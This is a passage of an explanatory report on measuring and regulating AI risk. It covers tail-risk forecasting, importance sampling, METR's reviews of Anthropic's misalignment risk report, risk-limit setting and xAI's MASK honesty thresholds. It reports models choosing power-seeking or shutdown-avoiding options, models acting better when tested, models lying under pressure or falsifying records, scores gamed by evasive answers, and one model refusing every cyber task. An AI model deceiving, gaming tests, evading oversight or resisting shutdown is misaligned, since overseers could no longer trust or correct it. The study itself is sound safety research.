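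Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose options that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. They asked multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 versions of the developer's instructions to the model. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no version in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, and those are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in an open-ended task.

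A developer could use these forecasts to decide which dangers need more work before release, but they are best guesses without confidence bounds, so a regulator couldn't yet use them to certify a system. If the limit were one in a million and the forecast one in 5 million, a typical error would be large enough that the true risk could exceed the limit. The forecasts also rely on only ten queries, so they can change a lot with the choice of test set. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only up to hundreds of thousands.

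### Estimating rare answers to a single query

Forecasts of this kind need a probability for each query, and sampling thousands of answers to find it is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established technique for studying rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

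Estimated risk = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ *h* × (*P*<sub>original</sub> ÷ *P*<sub>altered</sub>)

Here *k* is the number of answers. For each answer, *h* is 1 if an AI judge labels it harmful and 0 if not, and the two *P*s are the probabilities that the original and altered models would produce it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model would produce about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as one-thousandth of an answer, because the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce it. The 50 answers therefore add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Five hundred samples from the original model itself would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

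Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. They also drew 10,000 answers to each request from the original models to compare with their estimates. These answers show that a single try can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. More tries could also reverse which of two models looked safer.

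For most requests, importance sampling with 1,000 samples gave results close to those from direct sampling with 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, though that test used only two models and 20 queries per fault. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm a probability much below one in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The experiment therefore can't check their far smaller estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. The estimates can also be too low if the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered one almost never gives.

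Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal values, unlike the black-box test that Levy and Perl propose. The experiment covered single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering, so it provides little evidence about agents that carry out long tasks.

### Small changes of wording

An accurate estimate for one query may not apply to the same question worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguard. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

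Levy and Perl misdescribe the source of their claim that small changes make models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl co-wrote, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 open models of modest size on 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 different layouts and wordings. An AI judge scored the 35,200 answers. The gap between a model's safety scores with the best and worst wordings was at least 5 percentage points for most models and 20 for Mixtral 8x7B.

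Models may switch between answering and refusing more often than this gap suggests, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the score. If a new wording makes a model refuse ten requests it had answered and answer ten it had refused, its score doesn't change. But the gap is between the two most extreme of 20 wordings, and most pairs of wordings didn't differ significantly. The experiment also didn't include the leading models of its time.

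Whoever picks the wording of test requests can influence whether a model passes. The simplest remedy is to sample both the questions and their wordings at random from real use. The tester must also not count every rewording as a separate test, because answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If a test used 20 wordings of each of 160 requests and none of the 3,200 answers were harmful, a tester who treated the answers as independent would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If answers to the same request always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 160 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.9%.

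### What more tests can't fix

Even billions of tests give a reliable bound on risk only if they resemble later use. Stanovsky and colleagues contrast AI with cars. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to expect that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory predicts which changes to a prompt will make a language model unsafe, so the researchers reject benchmarks as a basis for approval. For high-risk uses, they would require human oversight and audits of what systems do in practice.

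This objection does not apply to all testing. A random sample of real queries gives a valid bound on the risk without any theory of how the model works, just as a poll can predict an election without explaining why people vote the way they do. The objection is much stronger once the queries change, which happens because users find new purposes for a model and attackers keep looking for weaknesses and share what works. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and list changes in use as a question for future research.

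Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and did so accurately. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the unseen queries were new versions of requests already in the 30% sample. The result supports forecasts for familiar requests in new words, but not for new kinds of request.

Tests also find only the failures the judge is told to look for. A judge that checks for instructions on making weapons won't detect that a model gives worse medical advice to some patients, however many answers it reads. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend) might do harm in ways the judge can't detect. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it would in use.

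### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Developers have no failure rate to measure for the worst outcomes, so they argue from several kinds of evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument about misalignment. The argument has eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Anthropic grades many of the claims in words. For instance, it considers severe and pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed "very unlikely", and if such misalignment exists, it considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

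Verbal ratings such as "somewhat likely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, then 40% of the danger remains, twice as much as if it means 80%. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had argued, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's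 methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

A method that would give the same answer whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence for either. A finding of low risk also holds only as long as the reason for it does. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause harm, each more capable model needs a new argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

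METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. The reviewers had more access this time and used extensive unpublished data. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July. Independent review can expose weak reasoning in this way, but the risk estimate is still a judgement rather than a measured probability.

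### Measuring risk after release

After release, a developer no longer has to guess what users will ask. In about seven hours, a service with 10 million uses a day handles the 3 million queries needed to check a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence. But someone still has to grade all the answers, just as in a test before release.

Automatic detectors can do much of the grading, but rare failures are hard to pick out. Suppose 10 of the 10 million daily answers are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag nine harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, and people would have to read them all to find the nine. Detectors can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters, which led it to revise an earlier risk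 rating for chemical and biological weapons.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a paper from November, propose a model that would estimate risk continually while a system is in use. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among three sources: the system's data, its hardware, and its models or algorithms. The monitor repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings.
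2. It measures how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction.
3. It estimates which of the three sources best explains the difference.
4. It updates its model and, if the risk is too high, changes how the system uses its data, hardware or algorithms.

The monitor tracks fast changes in behaviour separately from slow changes in the underlying risk, so that one odd exchange doesn't count as a lasting fault. This would help if a system became more dangerous after an update or a change in its users, a problem that a certificate can't solve.

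CENTRY infers risk from behaviour because it can't measure harm directly, and someone has to supply a scale for the harm and a limit for each source. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which source is responsible. Their rule also applies to the total risk, so one source can exceed its limit if the others stay well below theirs. With a limit of 1 for each of three sources, a system with risks of 2, 0.4 and 0.4 would comply, because the total of 2.8 is below the combined limit of 3.

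Banerjee and Raju prove that their method, CENTRY, stays within its risk limits only under stated assumptions. They demonstrate it with what they call an illustrative example, and their list of contributions includes theory and methods but no trial on a deployed system. CENTRY is therefore a design for a monitor, and there is no evidence yet that its estimates match the harm a real system causes.

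An earlier technique, prediction-powered risk monitoring, is closer to what a regulator could use. It combines many automatic labels with a small number of verified ones to calculate a lower bound on the current risk. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the limit, with a guaranteed maximum rate of false alarms. Certifying a system before release instead requires an upper bound below the limit. Some systems will meet neither condition, and lawmakers have to decide who bears the burden of proof in those cases.

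Monitoring suits harms that are small, visible and reversible, such as wrong refunds. It is a poor way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, since the first recorded case may be the one the limit was meant to prevent. It is also slow for very strict limits. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, would take over 12 years to complete 4.6 billion hours.

### What would settle the dispute

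Experiments could partly settle the disagreement about RoMA. Researchers could take a classifier that fails on about one in a million disturbed images and test it on 100 million. They would expect about 100 failures, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 20%, and could compare that rate with RoMA's estimate from the usual 1,000 copies of each image. If RoMA's estimates were accurate for many networks, the case for extrapolation would be far stronger. If they were often too low, a regulator should not accept a certificate based on them.

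Developers of language models could publish an upper bound on the rate of each type of failure before release, and an independent laboratory could then measure the actual rates in a random sample of real use. About 95% of the bounds stated with 95% confidence should be at or above the measured rates. The comparison should include updated models and services whose users have changed, because existing methods are weakest in those cases.

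Neither experiment could confirm a rate of one in a billion within a reasonable time. A regulator that wants a limit that strict would have to rely on the design of the whole system to meet it, with backups whose independence engineers can justify on grounds other than testing.

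## How much risk is acceptable and who decides

Tests and engineering analysis can estimate how often a system causes harm, but someone has to choose how much harm to allow. Where one accident can kill many people, regulators have often drawn the limit as a line on a plot of accident frequency against severity.

### Drawing a line across an F-N curve

A regulator can draw a criterion line on an F-N plot and require the whole curve to stay on or below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general formula:

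*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*<sup>α</sup>

*F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths. *C* is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α determines how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, and engineers call the line risk-neutral. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare, so the regulator treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

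For chemical plants and similar sites, the Netherlands sets *C* at 1 in 1,000 and α at 2. Suppose a plant has two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and happens once in 200,000 years, and the other kills 100 and happens once in 5 million years.

| Deaths | Plant's frequency of at least this many deaths | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 per million years | 10 per million years |
| 100 | 0.2 per million years | 0.1 per million years |

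The plant exceeds the line because of the larger accident, which accounts for less than a third of the plant's expected deaths. Halving the frequency of that accident would be just enough for the plant to comply and would prevent 10 deaths per million years. Halving the frequency of the smaller accident would prevent 25 but leave the plant above the line.

The Dutch line is a reference point rather than an absolute ban. Local authorities have to justify the risk from any site they allow, whether or not it exceeds the line.

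Britain's limit is much looser. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Later HSE guidance assumes that this point lies on a line with an α of 1, which would permit accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years, 1,000 times as often as the Dutch line permits. But the two limits serve different purposes, because a British company below the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

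### Why the lines can give inconsistent verdicts

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and contradictory conclusions.

Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its F-N curve is highest relative to the criterion line. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj compares two systems that both just meet a risk-neutral line with a *C* of 0.01. The first has only one possible accident, and its expected harm is 0.01 deaths a year. The second has many possible accidents, so its curve follows the line along its whole length. Its expected harm is 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as much, but the two systems are equally acceptable under the criterion.

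The contradiction appears when a regulator combines systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of 1 ÷ *N* accidents a year that kill *N* or more people. System 1 has one accident every 10 years, which kills 10 people, and system 2 has one every 100 years, which kills 100. Each system is exactly at its limit, so the pair should be exactly at the combined limit of 2 ÷ *N*. But the pair has 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, only 55% of the combined limit of 0.2, although neither system has become safer.

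Applying the original line to the pair doesn't help, because the limit for 10 or more deaths would then be 0.1 a year, and two systems that each passed alone would fail together. This problem could easily arise with AI, because a developer could present a chatbot, a coding agent and a search tool built on the same model as one system or as three.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, a form of expected harm in which the regulator decides how bad each possible accident would be. If badness is simply the number of deaths, each system in the example scores 1 a year and the pair scores 2, so grouping them doesn't change the total. HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, which it has since withdrawn, moved in this direction. It cited research that questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the mathematics and made expected loss of life the preferred measure.

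### Why a society may still care about the tail

Arguably, people can reasonably object to a possible catastrophe even if it adds little to expected deaths. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan for a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. Technical consultants found the site very safe, but the worst accident they considered credible could have killed up to 70,000 people. The political process then led to a rule that the terminal had to be far from any city. Lathrop suggests that analysts who call such decisions irrational because they don't minimise expected deaths may have chosen the wrong objective.

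British regulators also treat many deaths in one accident as worse than the same number of separate deaths. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about whether a safeguard costs too much should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community, which separate deaths would not do.

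Expected disutility can account for this by giving large accidents extra weight, but the weights can become extreme. Høj shows that α works like an exponent on the number of deaths. If one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, then with an α of 2, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. With an α of 3, the loss is 7,000 trillion francs, over 70 times the yearly output of the world economy. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage from large accidents and adding it to the total.

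Aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Lathrop cites a result by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who showed that a preference for spreading risk equally can favour rare, large accidents. Suppose one policy is certain to kill one known person out of two, while another has a 50% chance of killing both and otherwise kills neither. Expected deaths are the same, but only the second policy exposes both people to the same risk.

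Evans and Verlander's objection is therefore a good reason not to use a criterion line as the only test, but it doesn't show that only average deaths matter. A regulator could state openly how much extra weight it gives to large accidents. For AI, though, giving catastrophes more weight makes the result depend more on the probabilities that analysts know least about.

### Small rates and large populations

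A limit can look strict to each user and still permit many deaths. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, considers a driver-assistance system that causes one death per billion hours of use. If 100,000 cars each use it for 1,000 hours, a total of 100 million hours, the chance of at least one death is about 10%. With a million cars, the chance rises to 63%.

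Fraunhofer proposes a target of "effectively no fleet incidents", meaning that a critical event should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. The method preferably counts violations of safety goals rather than deaths, and gives less weight to less critical violations. In the simplest version, the weight falls by a factor of ten with each step down the car industry's scale of criticality.

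This target becomes stricter for each car as the fleet grows. It also raises the grouping problem again. If each fleet is allowed a 1% chance of a critical event, ten manufacturers with 100,000 cars each are together allowed a chance of nearly 10%, while one manufacturer with a million cars is allowed only 1%.

The effect is much larger for a popular AI service. Suppose a billion people each use the service ten times a day, and one use in a billion leads to a death. Each user's risk is about 1 in 274,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE suggests for risks imposed on the public. But the service would cause 10 deaths a day, or 3,650 a year. To cause only one death a year, it could cause no more than about one death in 3.65 trillion uses.

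Benefits grow with use too. If the same service prevented 10,000 deaths a year by catching illnesses early, withdrawing it would lead to deaths. A regulator therefore needs to know the risk to each person, the total harm and what people would use instead.

### Comparing limits across industries

Other industries have many limits that an AI regulator might copy, but they count different events over different kinds of exposure.

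| Setting | Limit | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | 1 in a billion | One type of catastrophic failure | Flight hour |
| Automated driving in the EU (indicative) | 1 in 10 million | Deaths | Hour of operation |
| American nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the reactor core | Reactor-year |
| British workplaces | 1 in 1,000 | Death of a given worker | Year |
| British public, risk imposed by others | 1 in 10,000 | Death of a given person | Year |
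| Homes near new Dutch plants | 1 in a million | Death of someone always at that spot | Year |
| Chinese generative AI | 1 in 10 | Output that contains a listed risk | Sampled output |

The nuclear limit is set per year and the driving limit per hour, so comparing the raw numbers makes the nuclear limit look 1,000 times looser. A reactor that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, so its limit is equivalent to one case of core damage in about 88 million hours, which looks almost nine times stricter than the driving limit. Neither comparison shows which industry is safer, because core damage can happen without killing anyone.

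Rates per use are just as easy to misread. At one harmful answer in a million uses, someone who uses a chatbot ten times a day has about a 1 in 274 chance of getting a harmful answer in a year. That is far higher than a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, although the rate per use may sound stricter. To compare two limits, a regulator has to convert them to the same period and the same harm, and check whether each covers one fault, one machine, one person or a whole population.

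Limits also depend on whether people chose the risk. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that multiplies a baseline risk of 1 in 10,000 a year by a policy factor. The factor ranges from 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose for their own enjoyment, to 0.01 for a factory that endangers its neighbours without benefiting them, so the acceptable risk varies 10,000-fold. By the same reasoning, an AI system that screens benefit claimants should meet a stricter limit than one that people choose to use for fun.

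HSE warns that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. An AI system differs from a chemical plant even more than a dam does.

### Why zero isn't always available

Lawmakers might try to avoid choosing a numerical risk limit by requiring that a model never produce a certain kind of output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some policies no filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one.

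Their theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite string of text, a filter that is a computer program, and a policy that is a fixed set of forbidden strings. A perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. A perfect filter would provide such an algorithm, because one could classify any string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and then checking whether the filter blocks it.

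For some policies, no algorithm can correctly classify every output as permitted or forbidden. A ban on computer programs that perform a harmful action is one example. Anyone can take a harmless program and add a harmful command that runs only after the original program finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether the original program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Under such a policy, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings. A filter can still block everything forbidden, but only if it also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, which may include useful ones such as a warning about a security flaw.

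The assumptions limit what the theorem shows about real products. If a chatbot's answers have a maximum length, the number of possible answers is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle. However, no general method can construct one for every length. Perfect filters also exist for lists of banned phrases and for programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps. The theorem sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use, because the strings that a filter misjudges might almost never occur.

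Amer and colleagues recommend that a ban defined by meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, the expected mix of uses and the kind of attacker. This is sensible because an absolute ban leaves a company to decide privately how many permitted outputs to block, but the theorem doesn't help anyone choose the error rate.

A ban on actions can sometimes be exact, because a monitor that can see and stop every command from an AI agent only has to block the forbidden ones.

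### What companies say they will accept

At present, AI developers mostly choose their own risk limits, and few state them as numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

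No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, though some specified one of the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but gave no tolerance for loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to its thresholds for misalignment, which it described as exploratory.

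The companies also didn't explain how they decide how much risk to tolerate. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on this. OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them judge their safeguards relative to competitors' practices. If one company lowers its standards, such a clause can let the others do the same, even though the total risk has increased.

These scores measure what companies promise in their policies, and their actual safety practices may be stronger or weaker. The criteria come from SaferAI's own framework, and SaferAI helped write one of the 12 policies, that of the Emirati company G42. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. But the finding about numerical tolerance depends little on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a policy includes a probability.

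### What experts say about who should choose

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, asked experts who should set thresholds. In autumn 2024, 166 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part, though not all answered every question. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

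| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts worried most that conflicts of interest could affect the choice (+1.54). They also feared that companies would play down risks to stay within the limits (+1.44). They gave only moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, limits from other industries or cost-benefit analysis (about +0.6 each). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

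The survey is good evidence that few of these experts trusted companies to decide alone, but weaker evidence for panels, because panels are easy to support in the abstract. If a panel includes both developers and the people they might harm, its members will often disagree, so a regulator would need to know whose view prevails. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

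### Who bears the risk and who benefits

The people exposed to a risk often aren't those who gain from it. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm but receive only a small share of the benefits. Hansson argues that everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, not to have such risks imposed on them. Except in unusual cases, he would let others override this right only when the exposure is in the exposed person's own interest.

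Suppose a bank's AI system prevents $10 million of fraud a year but wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts, costing each customer $2,000. The benefit is five times the total cost, so a limit based on expected harm could permit the system. But the customers whose accounts were frozen may gain nothing from it. Under Hansson's approach, the bank would have to justify the risk to them, perhaps by offering compensation and a quick appeal.

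Applied strictly, his rule could block technologies that help many people at a small risk to a few. British and Dutch regulators use a less demanding safeguard. They limit both the risk to each individual and the risk of large accidents. HSE's suggested limit on individual risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. An AI law could likewise cap the error rate for each affected group, however large the total benefit.

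### Legislatures, agencies, the public and developers

The case for letting legislatures decide is that acceptable risk is a political question. Hansson argues that elected representatives can weigh and bargain over concerns that risk analysis leaves out, such as social isolation. He would have experts investigate the facts and options but not make the decision. Experts can also be wrong, and for everyone else the chance of expert error may be a large part of the risk.

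Britain's 50-death criterion comes from a political judgement about the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed studies of the sites, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE then used that judgement as a guide for other sites. Legislators can make such a decision once, but they lack the time and technical knowledge to set a rate for every AI product.

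Expert agencies can set detailed limits and revise them as evidence improves. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* says that in Britain, Parliament defines the public attitude to major hazards and gives HSE the power to regulate them. An agency may still need outside pressure to state its limits openly. HSE's nuclear guidance, available from ONR, originated in 1986, when the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

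Public deliberation gives a say in the decision to people who would bear the risk but have little influence over legislators or companies. Lathrop suggests that no formula may settle what is fair, and that this may have to be left to political bargaining. Some respondents to the thresholds survey warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That lack of knowledge is a better reason to exclude the public from estimating a failure rate than from deciding whether a known rate is fair.

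The strongest argument for letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable is that they know their models best and can respond fastest to new evidence. But they profit from a release, while other people may bear much of the harm.

A reasonable division of responsibility would have the legislature decide which harms to limit and how much to protect people who did not choose the risk. An agency would turn those decisions into rates with stated units, after hearing from the people affected, and publish its reasons. Developers would supply evidence about their systems and could argue that a limit was unworkable, but they would not set the limits.

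## Whether a measurement stays reliable once companies must meet it

Developers may be able to meet a risk limit without making their systems safer, even when a public agency sets the limit. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to steer the economy. A test score that tracks safety well may stop doing so once a company needs a good score to release its product.

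A measure loses less of its reliability as a target when it is close to the harm itself. A carmaker would struggle to lower recorded deaths per mile without saving lives. But a developer can train a chatbot to answer 500 known questions safely without changing its other answers, and most tests of AI before release consist of questions or simulated tasks.

### How a score can improve without the system getting safer

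The simplest way to improve a test result without making a model safer is to train on the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests of a certain kind, including 50 of the 500 in a regulator's public test. If training corrects 45 of those 50 failures and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the rate on new requests stays at 10%. Developers can also train on the test by accident, because public test questions may end up in the text they collect for training.

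A developer can also make the model refuse more often. A risk-coverage curve would show this in a test of errors, but refusals also distort tests of ability. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% because Opus refused every task. A regulator who mistook this for inability would underestimate what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

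Whoever chooses the test conditions can make the test easy. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to fill in records, such as tax reports and medical claims, from a fixed set of facts. The models distorted 1.2% of the records on average, but 24.8% when the prompt implied an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts. A company that tested only the easier condition would report about a twentieth of the rate found in the harder one.

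Repeating a test has a similar effect. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, and a company may take it *k* times and report only the best result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>

The unsafe system has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. A regulator can correct for this by making each attempt stricter. To keep the overall chance at 5% with 14 attempts, each attempt may wrongly pass an unsafe system only 0.37% of the time. For a limit of one failure in a hundred, this raises the number of failure-free tests per attempt from 299 to 559. The correction less than doubles the testing per attempt, but it works only if the regulator knows how many attempts the company made.

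Developers have good reasons to test repeatedly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company ran safety tests throughout the model's training. But if a developer adjusts a model until it passes a particular set of questions, those questions no longer provide an independent check, so the final test needs questions that played no part in development.

### What xAI's limits permitted

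xAI is a useful case because it set numerical limits on how its own models behave. Its policy relied on quantitative tests more than most of the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a system. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

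MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the test has 1,000 questions and three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying is advantageous and records its answer.
2. The tester asks separately what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two. The answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them.

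MASK's test situations include professional communication, reporting statistics and requests for disinformation, according to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a summary of the project. Scale AI, which helped collect the data, explains that some prompts openly ask for a false position, while others apply pressure more subtly. MASK separates lying from being wrong, so a model that repeats a falsehood under pressure is not counted as lying if it believes the falsehood.

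The scoring rule also lets a developer lower its model's dishonesty rate by training the model to evade questions. Suppose a model lies on 600 of the 1,000 questions. If its developer trains it to dodge 150 of those 600, its dishonesty rate falls from 60% to 45%. The model now meets xAI's limit, although it doesn't tell the truth any more often.

A limit of 1 in 2 was also lenient compared with other models' rates. *The MASK Benchmark*, another summary of the research, gives a range of 20% to 60% for the models tested, so the limit excluded only those near the top of that range. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, already met it. Its model card reports a rate of 43% and is dated 20 August 2025, the same date as the framework.

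A determined user can ask more than one restricted question, which weakens the limit on them even though it sounds like the stricter of the two. If a model answers just under 5% of such questions, each independently, someone who asks 14 has about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety policies, found that neither limit was tied to a specific threat or safeguard. Without such a link, it is hard to tell whether a rate of 5% is dangerous.

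### What xAI's models scored

Most of the scores below come from xAI's model cards, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The scores for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's product page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The figure for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
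|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (November 2025) | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning (November 2025) | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
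| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

Two of the results exceeded the limit. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 anyway, arguing that its dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These may be good reasons to think the model posed less risk, but the framework made no exception for weaker or specialised models. Outsiders get little assurance from a limit that a company can waive after seeing the result.

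Grok 4.1 passed narrowly. With 1,000 questions, an observed rate of 49% has a 95% upper confidence bound of nearly 52%, so the model would have failed if the limit had applied to that bound.

Test conditions also influenced the scores. xAI tested Grok 4 with an instruction to be honest, which it also gives the model in its own products. The MASK paper found that such an instruction improved honesty by about 12%. Grok 4's score may therefore overstate its honesty in products that omit the instruction.

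The biggest drop in the table, from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, coincides with a change in scoring. MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since an actor who reads out a false line isn't lying. But someone has to decide which cases are obvious, and a reader who sees only the answer may still be misled. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the fall may reflect a more honest model, a more lenient rule, or both. Scoring the same answers under both rules would separate the two effects.

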